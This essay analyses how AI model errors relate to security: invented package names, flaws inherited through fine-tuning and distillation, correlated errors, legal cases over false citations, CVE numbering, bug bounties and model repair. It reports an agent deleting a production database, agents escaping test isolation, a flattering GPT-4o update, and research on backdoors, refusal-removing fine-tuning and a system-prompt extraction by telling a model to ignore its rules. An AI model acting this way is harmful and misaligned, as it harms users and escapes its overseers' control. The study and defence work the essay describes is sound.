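Most false answers meet none of the tests for a security problem. Suppose a customer asks the shop's AI assistant when a chair manufacturer was founded, and it says 1962 instead of 1926. An attacker can't exploit this mistake, it changes none of the shop's records, and no safeguard depends on the year. The customer should still get a correct answer, but that doesn't require the security team.

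| Error | Can someone exploit it? | Does it break a security property by itself? | Does it remove a protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented package name that recurs | Yes, if an outsider can register it | No | No |
| Missing check on the invoice page | Yes, once the page is online | Not until somebody requests the wrong invoice | Yes |
| Deleted production database | Not shown | Yes, availability at least | No, only an instruction |
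| Agents breaking into Hugging Face | Not needed for the harm | Yes | Yes, the isolation of the test |
| Wrong founding year | No | No | No |

Invented package names, the best-measured case, show that an accidental error can give an attacker an opening. Without an attacker, an invented name causes only a failed installation and some annoyance, so this case doesn't support the premise that an unreliable model can do security harm on its own. The evidence for that premise comes from cases like the deleted database, in which the harm was complete before any adversary could appear. These individual incidents show that such harm occurs but not how often, and they involve agents with the power to change things. A model that only produces text can do security harm without an attacker mostly by disclosing something confidential, or when a person or program acts on what it writes.

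The tests also depend on the setting. The wrong founding year would become a security problem if the shop's staff used that year to verify callers who claimed to represent the manufacturer. A deployer therefore can't tell which errors are security problems from the text alone.

### What the wrong label costs

Suppose a shop's assistant answers 20,000 questions a month and gets 2% of them wrong. If the shop called every error a security issue, it would have 400 security incidents a month. Staff would soon stop reading the reports carefully and could miss the one in which the assistant gave out a customer's address. Security tools would be of little use for the other errors, since encryption and access controls can't correct a wrong date. Some security practices would do harm. Keeping a flaw secret until the supplier has a fix makes sense when attackers could use it, but people who rely on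 a medical chatbot need to hear about a wrong dosage immediately.

If no model errors were treated as security issues, the exploitable ones would be left to quality teams, who rank problems by how often they occur and how much trouble they usually cause. A package name invented by a model would rank low, because the developer sees an error message and tries something else. Once an attacker registers that name, the developer installs the attacker's package without seeing an error, and the quality team would receive one fewer complaint.

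## How a flaw passes from one model to many users

The five models Churilov tested came from four companies, so an attacker who registered a made-up package name that all five produced could attack customers of all four. The premise that one model's flaws pass to everything built on it is about more direct sharing, where products contain the same model, a modified copy of it or a model trained on its output.

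### Fine-tuned copies

Suppose a software supplier downloads an openly available model, fine-tunes it on conversations about deliveries and returns, and sells the result to furniture shops. Behavior that this training doesn't affect tends to remain in the model, which is why some backdoors survived later training on clean data. TC260 warns about this kind of reuse but gives no measurements.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both erred at random would pick the same one a third of the time. A Llama model that also handles images and the related text-only Llama picked the same wrong option 97% of the time when both erred.

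Developers can also pass on parts other than the weights. CAICT reports that the Chinese vocabulary full of spam phrases carried over into GPT-5.

Fine-tuning can also weaken the original model's safeguards. If the new examples contain no refusals, nothing in the training preserves the model's tendency to refuse. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Ordinary, harmless training sets weakened the refusals too, though less. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so the figures may not hold today. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated questions.

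The supplier's assistant may therefore have inherited the original's mistakes, and it may answer some requests the original would refuse. But Musser and colleagues pointed out that an attack on the original may fail on an adapted copy. The shops can't rely on the developer's test results, because the developer tested a different set of weights.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Distillation copies a model's behaviour without copying its weights. A developer trains a student model, usually the smaller of the two, to imitate answers produced by a teacher model. One would expect the student to learn only what those answers contain, so that the developer could control what it learns by filtering them.

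In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference from data that never mentions it. They gave the teacher a system prompt saying that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every continuation that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned the student, a copy of the original model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's far more often than before. With owls and a small OpenAI model, the share rose from about 12% to about 60%. They reported that students could also pick up harmful tendencies this way, which matters more for security.

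The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose both start from the same weights and the teacher has since moved by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that describes how each output changes with each weight. On any given inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A small training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. Multiplying this movement by the teacher's gives

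$$\Delta\cdot(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2,$$

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on lists of numbers therefore never moves the student away from it, and usually moves it closer, although the numbers have nothing to do with owls. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, and the product can then have either sign. The calculation covers only one small step, and it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be.

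Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether the shared origin is necessary. They used families of small open models that differ in random starting weights, the order of training data, or both. They also trained control students on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives their results for the Pythia family. The rise is in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal.

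| What teacher and student share | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base is therefore not necessary, but without one the effect is usually tiny. Sharing a base mattered much less in another kind of distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. With this method, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This was partly because those probabilities include the ones for animal names, and leaving the names out greatly reduced the transfer.

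The number experiments are also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to fine-tune with less computation. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a layer of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank-8 correction has 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights.

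The transfer also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, Nief and colleagues trained a student model with the standard system prompt of Alibaba's Qwen model. When they tested it with the same prompt, 50.4% of its answers mentioned wolves. With an empty prompt, 12.9% did, compared with a baseline of 8.9%.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the effect is typically absent when all the weights are free to change, and that more training data strengthens it. But Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a small model by training all the weights, so calling it an "artifact" goes a little too far. The link to LoRA isn't very reassuring anyway, since many commercial fine-tuning services use it.

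An attacker would struggle to rely on an effect this inconsistent. But a developer could also miss it by testing a student model without the system prompt used in training. The shop's customers would then see the inherited trait as soon as the product added that prompt.

### Updates that nobody installs

When a host changes a model, deployers who rent it can acquire a new flaw without changing anything themselves. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI said had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later.

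OpenAI explained in May that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Results from its usual tests and from a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected a subtle change.

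Although this flaw was learned, OpenAI repaired it quickly because it still had the old weights. Going back to an earlier version is the closest thing a host has to a reliable patch, but it only removes flaws that came with the update. It doesn't fix prompt injection, for instance, which affects every earlier version as well.

Anthropic's account of September 2025 describes three faults of a different kind. They lowered the quality of its Claude models during August and early September, although the weights hadn't changed:

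- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer prompts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- From 25 August, a wrong server setting occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.
- A change to the code that selects the next token exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The most probable token could then drop out of the selection.

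All three were ordinary software faults that engineers could find and fix, but this took weeks, partly because Anthropic's own tests did not detect the problems users were reporting. Customers cannot tell whether a model has become worse or the server running it is faulty.

### When everybody uses the same model

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if all the plants are alike. Computer security has long used the same comparison.

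Suppose three insurers each use a model to screen claims, and each wrongly rejects 5% of honest customers. If the errors are independent, the share of people whom all three would reject is

$$0.05^3 = 0.0125\%.$$

If the three insurers share one model and give it the same information, they all wrongly reject the same 5% of customers. Among a million customers, that is 50,000 people rejected by all three, compared with 125 if the errors were independent. The total number of wrong rejections is 150,000 in both cases. With independent errors, about 14% of customers would be wrongly rejected at least once, but nearly all of them could go to another insurer. Sharing a model concentrates the errors on fewer people, none of whom can get cover from another of the three. A fraudster who learns to fool one insurer can also fool the other two.

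Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even though it is more accurate than what it replaces. For example, two firms might choose in random order, each hiring one of three candidates worth 10, 5 and 0 to an employer. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm. In the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect ranking, a ranking's probability is multiplied by a constant factor below 1 for each pair in the wrong order. If that factor is 0.5 for the firms' own rankings and 0.46 for the algorithm's, the algorithm puts the best candidate first 59.8% of the time, compared with 57.1% for each firm's own ranking.

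Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, the two people they hire are worth 12.36 together on average, compared with 12.41 if each firm ranks the candidates itself. When the shared ranking puts the best candidate last, both firms miss her, whereas a second, independent ranking would give her another chance.

The loss in this example is only about half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on such losses in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. This conclusion is about averages, so it offers little reassurance to applicants whom every employer rejects.

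#### Different models, similar mistakes

Buying models from different developers should make errors more independent, but it may help less than a buyer expects. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

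One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. A deployer who used one model to check the other would have caught almost none of the errors on those questions.

The 60% is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Insurers can't use it in their calculation, which depends on how often both models are wrong together. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, and people who take the same exam agree on those too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike.

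They also simulated hiring, with 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' preferences were random and independent, only $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In a fuller simulation, applicants who found a job under a single shared model tended to get one they preferred, because the few applicants the model ranked highly could choose among several offers.

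In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) investigated when in training such agreement arises. They had ten models choose between two invented applicants at a time, across 76 occupations, before and after the training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. The share of applicants whom all ten rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, partly because the finished models were better at recognising the stronger applicant. But that share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups after the training. The finished models were also 3.6% less likely to pick older applicants, a shift that appeared in eight of the ten models, each from a different company. For one family of models, they traced the age bias to fine-tuning on example answers.

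*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Interpreting these figures requires a comparison with human forecasters, because forecasters' errors can correlate without a shared flaw. If two careful forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are off by 0.7 in the same direction.

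### What the shop can do about it

CAICT says companies like the furniture shop can only add document collections and filters afterwards, because they don't know the upstream model's data, design and parameters. A document collection helps when the assistant lacks a fact, such as the return period, and a filter helps when a program can recognise the bad output, such as a card number. Neither would stop the refund model from approving a refund for an undamaged table with the right stickers on it.

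Some hosts also let the shop choose a dated version of a model, which puts off changes until the shop has tested them or the host retires that version. This protects against an update like the one to GPT-4o, but it would not have protected anyone from Anthropic's faults, which affected the servers.

The shop can also keep its own test questions, but it needs many of them. If an update raises the assistant's error rate from 2% to 4%, the shop must grade about 1,100 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Rarer faults are even harder to detect; when 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, a batch of 50 test questions had about a two-in-three chance of missing the problem.

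### Is a shared software library any different?

Ordinary software flaws spread widely too. A flaw in Log4j, a free library that many programs use to record events, became public in December 2021. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially worded line of text. The developers released a fix within days, then released more because the first was incomplete. Companies spent months finding which of their products contained the library, and a US government review board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade.

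Log4j shows that wide spread and slow repair are not peculiar to AI. The differences depend on how the shop gets its model:

| | Shared software library | Model on a host's servers | Downloaded and fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to find affected products | Search for the library's name and version | Ask each deployer which model it uses | Ask the seller which model it started from |
| How a repair reaches them | Each product takes in the new version | The host changes the model for everyone | Each seller fine-tunes a new base model |
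| How to check the repair | Read the change and repeat the attack | Repeat the attack and many variations | The same, separately for every copy |

A host can repair a model faster than users of Log4j could repair that library, because the host's customers don't have to install anything. A fine-tuned copy is harder to repair than Log4j, because its seller can't insert the developer's corrected weights without losing the fine-tuning, and so has to repeat the fine-tuning and the tests. A distilled student model is even harder to trace than a fine-tuned copy, since it needn't contain any of its teacher's files.

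A flaw in one model can therefore spread to many users, with exceptions, but spread alone doesn't set AI apart. Fine-tuned and distilled models are the strongest case for treating this spread as a new problem, because correcting the original model doesn't correct them.

### Who pays for a false answer

The chain ends with someone who relies on the output. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on two cases in which lawyers had cited court decisions that did not exist. In a housing dispute with the borough of Haringey, a barrister had cited five. She denied using AI, but the court concluded that she had either used it or deliberately included false citations. Another judge had already ordered her and the law centre she was working with to pay £2,000 each. In the other case, an £89 million claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had found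 them with AI tools, and his solicitor had not checked them. The court referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators and warned that such conduct could amount to contempt of court. The false citations harmed the lawyers, as well as opponents and judges who had spent time looking for the cases.

Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a report on its welfare compliance system. After the report came out in 2025, a Sydney academic noticed that it cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The government then published a corrected version, which included a disclosure that the consultants had used GPT-4o. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee, but the government still paid the rest.

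In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a discount for funeral travel after his trip. The airline refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The conversation took place in November 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the airline didn't explain how its chatbot worked, so the case may not involve a large model. The reasoning would still apply to one, since the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

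No model developer was a party to the court and tribunal cases, and Deloitte paid the Australian refund. The people who put the false text into use owed a duty to those who relied on it, whatever tool had produced it. All these errors were discovered because somebody could look up a citation or compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's written policy. False answers that nobody checks do users just as much harm, but they don't lead to court cases.

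In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. Across 24 kinds of risk, the experts judged AI users and other affected people to be the most exposed, but assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Responsibility in the study means being able to address a risk, being obliged to, and allowing the harm by failing to act.

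These opinions cover 24 very different risks, including weapons and unemployment, and do not measure who has suffered losses. Saeri and colleagues see the mismatch as an incentive problem, because those who could prevent the harm are not the ones who suffer it. The legal and commercial cases fit that description only partly, because the lawyers, Deloitte and the airline could not have corrected a model but could have checked its output before anyone relied on it.

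## Testing, reporting and repairing model flaws, and who is obliged to

A lawyer can look up a citation from an AI model before filing it. The model's developer has the harder job of finding out how the model fails before anyone relies on it, and then addressing those failures. The premise that nobody can patch learned flaws and check the repair, as engineers do with software, covers several tasks. Somebody has to find the flaw, report it to a person who can act, change something, and confirm that the change worked.

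### What 3,000 clean answers prove

Suppose the furniture shop draws 3,000 questions at random from its chat logs, puts them to its assistant, and finds no wrong refund amount in the answers. If the assistant fails on a share $p$ of such questions, independently each time, the chance of a completely clean test is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.1\%.$$

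If the true failure rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one in twenty tests of 3,000 trials would show no failures. The shop can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%. For $n$ trials with no failures, this upper limit is approximately $3/n$. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

A limit of 0.1% allows up to 20 wrong refund amounts a month at a shop that answers 20,000 questions a month, and up to 10,000 failures a day at a host that handles ten million queries a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the host would have to run and grade about 30 million trials without a failure. The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero.

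The calculation also assumes that future questions resemble the tested ones, but chat logs from the summer contain few questions about Christmas deliveries. The result applies only to the version that the shop tested. Nobody can tell from the weights what a round of fine-tuning has changed, so the shop has to restart its count of clean answers after each new version.

None of this covers an attacker, because the bound concerns an average over questions that arrive by chance. Writing $D$ for the mix of ordinary inputs, the test supports

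$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\text{the model fails on } x]\le 0.001,$$

but a fraudster doesn't draw his input from $D$. Suppose one honest photo in a billion happens to contain the sticker pattern that fools the refund model. The chance that 3,000 random photos include it is 0.0003%, and even a million photos would include it only about once in a thousand such tests. The fraudster puts the pattern in every photo he sends, and for him the model fails every time.

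The shop could instead hire people to attack the model. If 3,000 of their attacks fail, the same formula applies, but only to further attacks of the kind this team would try. A better team would try a different mix of attacks, and the first team's result gives no upper bound on how often those would succeed. For most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, the reported attack success rates were near zero before adaptive attackers broke them.

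Random testing can miss flaws in ordinary software too. If 3,000 test customers each request their own invoice, the tests won't reveal that a permission check is missing. Engineers find this flaw by reading the code or by asking what a dishonest customer might try. For a model, only the second method currently works well.

### A CVE number for gradient descent

In March 2020 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports between finders and suppliers, published a note about a flaw that is not specific to any one product. It affects classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps. An attacker who can influence the input to such a classifier can make it give whatever wrong answer they choose. This takes seconds to weeks of computing time on ordinary machines.

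The note is unusual for a vulnerability report. The centre notified no suppliers, because the flaw is generic, and left the severity fields blank. It knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training but warned that this guarantees nothing. It also recommended layers of ordinary protection around the model, since in that respect a machine-learning tool "is not different from other software".

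The note has an internal number but no CVE number. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) worked through what would happen if it got one. The question was practical because two of the four researchers worked at the same centre, which can assign CVE numbers itself.

The first difficulty is finding a supplier, because nobody owns gradient descent. MD5, an old method of computing fingerprints of files, is a precedent for giving a flawed algorithm a CVE number, but an internet standards body published it and could act as its owner.

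The rules then require a single number for every product that uses the method, because nobody knows a secure way to train with it. Security teams usually find affected machines with a scanner that looks up product versions, which wouldn't work here because companies rarely disclose how they trained their models. A team would also learn very little about its own model from a number shared by almost every neural network.

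The standard system for scoring severity runs from 0 to 10 and is based on the reasonable worst case, which is a problem for an algorithm that can end up in anything, including a car. An attacker may be able to act over a network, automatically, without logging in and without any help from the victim, and the car may crash. Spring and colleagues therefore arrived at 10.0, the maximum, even after setting the effect on confidentiality to none. They suspected that the scoring system was at fault. That seems right, because a score can't help anyone set priorities if it is the same for a toy image sorter and a self-driving car.

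Finally, the CVE number would stay open indefinitely because the only known remedy was layered protection, yet many organisations require their staff to promptly fix every flaw that has one.

Read literally, the 2020 rules entitled the flaw to a number. Several of the centre's analysts nevertheless preferred to list it in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of general kinds of mistake for which nobody expects a patch. Spring and colleagues were unsure whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

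They also considered assigning vulnerability numbers to trained models instead of algorithms. Their example was a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two kinds of person-detecting model. A published model is a product with a name and a version, so advice about it can be specific. The operator might switch to infrared cameras, because a pattern of heat is much harder to make than a printed one. But at the time, all trained models were vulnerable to attackers who knew how the models were defended, so every new model would be released with vulnerability numbers for flaws that hadn't been fixed.

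The CVE system may already include a learned flaw, CVE-2019-8760. It concerned Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone by recognising its owner's face. A three-dimensional model of that face could fool the system, and Apple recorded the flaw as fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". The flaw was in one company's product, had a fixed version, and broke the undisputed rule that only the phone's owner should get in. Gradient descent lacked all of these. The case suggests that a learned flaw can fit the CVE system when the product does one narrow job.

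### Where the rules stand now

Under the CVE Program's rules of August 2026, an authority must not decide whether to give a flaw a CVE number solely by the type of technology, and the rules name artificial intelligence as an example. It should number a flaw whether or not a fix exists. If it can't decide after a serious effort, it should lean towards assigning one.

Other numbering rules still fit models badly. The rules give flaws separate numbers only if a supplier can fix them separately. For example, one jailbreak might disguise a request as a stage play, and another might translate it into a rare language. Training a model to resist the first might also stop the second, but the developer can only find out by trying. The rules recommend a single number in cases of doubt, which could put hundreds of jailbreaks under one entry.

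Under another rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique is normally not a vulnerability. This is sensible for spam filters, because otherwise every reworded spam message would need a number. The rule presumably covers prompt-injection detectors too. Whether a model's trained refusals count as such a technique is a matter of judgement, but if they do, most jailbreaks fall outside the system.

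A working group of the programme has tried to settle such questions with a draft playbook for companies that release products that contain AI. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group stressed that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. Problems in applications are easier to catalogue because an application has an owner and a version number.

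A record from November 2026, for example, describes a flaw in OpsTree REMS, up to version 1.0.0, that let a logged-in user get a chat assistant to reveal its hidden system prompt by telling it to ignore its rules. The record names the product, the versions and the web address that accepts the chat messages. That gives the flaw a rough location, but the address is only where the attack enters, and another model behind it might have refused.

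In mid-November, CIRCL, a computer incident response centre in Luxembourg, listed 29 CVE records under that flaw's weakness class, compared with about 100,000 new CVE records of all kinds in 2026 alone. The 29 leave out any such flaws recorded under a different class and the many findings that never get a CVE number, so the comparison doesn't show that such flaws are rare.

### Which reports companies accept

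Someone who finds a flaw needs someone to report it to, and ideally a reason to do so. Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) collected every disclosure policy they could find among 264 AI vendors, drawn from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm.

Ninety-six of the vendors, or 36%, had no public channel for reports at all. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 21 vendors gave only a contact address. Just 48 of the 264 mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues then counted which kinds of flaw these policies accepted or excluded:

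| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Missing or broken authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Poisoned training data | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The more a flaw resembles a conventional security breach, the more readily companies accept reports of it. The counts are small and most vendors say nothing about most kinds of flaw, so percentages calculated from them would look more precise than they are.

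Only two vendors gave the impossibility of a patch as a reason for exclusion. Google explains that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", and OpenAI excludes some issues because it cannot fix them directly. Eight vendors pointed to a lack of demonstrated impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five said that nobody could reproduce it consistently, and four accepted a low risk. Vendors more often deny that these are security flaws than admit they can't repair them. Such an admission is also less attractive in a public document, so repair may be the real problem more often than the stated reasons suggest.

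A company whose policy excludes jailbreaks may still read reports about them. Google has a separate channel for abuse of its products, and some companies pay for particularly general jailbreaks. Of 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than they did for most comparable ones, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than its top reward for an ordinary one.

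Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving 47 of the vendors. Most of these concerned harmful or false content, which was the kind of report the vendors were least likely to welcome in their policies. Users with the most common sort of complaint therefore often have no obvious place to send it. The incidents came from a public database that covers many sorts of harm, so the figure isn't a count of security incidents.

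#### Disclosure without a fix

The usual embargo on publishing a flaw is based on the expectation that the supplier will patch it. If the supplier has no repair to offer, the embargo has no natural end date. Spring and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers who attack machine learning mostly publish without warning anyone, and predicted that this would cause conflict with security teams.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose models. People who find flaws would report them on a standard form, so that developers can more easily reproduce the flaws and sort the reports. Developers would accept reports of a wide range of flaws, including ones that breach no classical security property, and promise not to sue people who test in good faith. A shared body would pass each report to everyone it may concern.

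Ordinary bug bounties lack a shared body to pass reports between companies. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, and someone who reports it to the first company has no easy way to warn the second. But a shared body would also mean that more people know about a flaw that nobody can quickly fix.

The form would need to require more than evidence that an attack succeeded when run on a laptop. CSET's *Securing AI* argues that attacks on machine learning tend to ignore practical obstacles such as getting access, changes in lighting, or a second sensor that would detect the attack. It recommends that disclosures include working exploits more often. For a sticker pattern, a photo taken in a living room would give the shop much more information than an altered image file.

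### Five ways to repair a model

The shop's supplier has several options once it accepts that the sticker pattern works, and they differ mostly in what testing can show afterwards.

| Method | Cost | Typical side effect | What a check can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training again from the start | As much as the original training | A new model with its own unknown flaws | That the bad data is gone; for behaviour, only what the tests cover |
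| Fine-tuning | Low to moderate | Worse results on other tasks or weaker refusals | Only what the tests cover |
| Editing weights | Low | Changes to related answers | The edited answer and the neighbouring ones tested |
| A filter outside the model | Low | Blocks some honest requests | A fixed rule completely; a learned filter only by testing |
| Withdrawal, or return to an older version | Loss of the service or of recent improvements | Older flaws may come back | Certain on the host's servers, but not for downloaded copies |

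Gilbert + Tobin warn that retraining usually means taking a model offline, so a company must choose between running a flawed system and suspending it. Companies do face that choice, but a host can train the new version while customers still use the old one. It is harder to decide how much harm the old version may do in the meantime.

Machine unlearning is a special form of fine-tuning and has the same problem with verification. Editing is different enough to need an explanation. A layer of a network turns an input vector $k$ into an output $Wk$, where $W$ is a table of weights. Suppose $k$ stands for a chair manufacturer and the layer's output leads to the wrong founding year, while another output $v$ would lead to the right one. A simple edit is

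$$W' = W + \frac{(v-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}.$$

Multiplying this by $k$ gives exactly $v$, so the edit works. For any other input $q$, the output changes by

$$(v-Wk)\,\frac{k^{\top}q}{k^{\top}k}.$$

If $q$ stands for a similar manufacturer and the fraction is 0.2, a fifth of the correction also applies to that manufacturer, whose founding year was already right. Practical methods choose the change so that it disturbs common inputs less, but the layer still uses the same weights for everything it handles. Editing also requires a specific vector $k$ to target. There may be one for a founding year, but nobody knows which vector stands for all the sticker patterns that might fool the refund model.

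An engineer can add a filter that blocks automatic payment of every claim above €500, and can tell from reading the rule that it covers all future claims. This is a repair in the classical sense, although the model is as easy to fool as before. A filter that tries to recognise suspicious stickers is itself a learned model, so it has the same testing problem. CERT/CC warns that cleaning up inputs before they reach a classifier doesn't work against an attacker who knows about the cleaning.

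#### A repair that held and one that misfired

The clearest and simplest success was OpenAI's removal of excessive flattery from GPT-4o by returning to the previous weights, whose behaviour it already knew. Apple instead changed its models to address the Face ID flaw, but it published no details of what it changed or how it tested the result. The CVE record shows that Apple considered the flaw fixed, but not whether a slightly better mask would still have worked.

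Repairing one flaw in a model can introduce others. Earlier image generators tended to draw white people when a request did not specify ethnicity. Google tuned its Gemini image generator to show a wider range of people, and it then drew German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian. In February 2024, Google paused the generation of images of people. Google said the tuning had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong, and that the model had also become much more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests.

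The attempt to correct one fault produced two others. They were easy to see without special tools, but someone had to think of asking for historical soldiers, and a test set built around the original complaint would contain doctors and teachers. Spracklen and colleagues measured a similar problem when fine-tuning reduced the number of package names one model invented but halved its score on a coding test.

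These cases support a limited form of the premise about repair. Developers do repair models, sometimes well. When they do it by changing weights, their evidence that the repair worked is almost entirely test results, because examining the changed weights has so far added little.

### What European law requires

Unlike most laws, the EU's AI Act of 2024 names learned flaws. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's creditworthiness, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their life. Because the article covers all three, a provider must deal with false answers as well as protect its servers.

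Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws", a term the Act doesn't define. A provider who cannot resolve a flaw can still control for it, for instance by limiting what the system may decide alone, so the article doesn't require a fix where none exists. It sets no figure for robust accuracy and leaves much of the meaning of "appropriate" to technical standards and courts.

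These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. As of December 2026, Article 15 therefore doesn't yet bind anyone.

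The main duty falls on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name. A deployer has to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. The furniture shop's assistant probably isn't high-risk, but a system that a similar shop used to sort job applications would be.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had a separate duty to document each model and tell companies that build on it about its capabilities and limits. Developers who publish their weights under a free licence are mostly exempt, which leaves a gap where fine-tuned copies are hardest to trace. Developers of the most powerful models, presumed to be those trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations, have further duties whether or not they publish the weights. They must test their models, including by attacking them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents,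 and protect the models against theft.

These duties don't give a customer the right to have a particular flaw fixed. If the shop's supplier finds that the model it rents from the developer mistakes stickers for broken legs, what the developer owes the supplier depends mostly on their contract.

### Voluntary guidance in Europe and America

ETSI, a European standards body, has published baseline security requirements that cover AI systems from design to disposal, based on a code of practice by the British government. Developers should provide security updates where possible, which allows for flaws that can't be patched. They should also treat a major update like a new model and test it again, which is sensible because earlier test results don't carry over. The requirements are voluntary unless a contract or a law refers to them.

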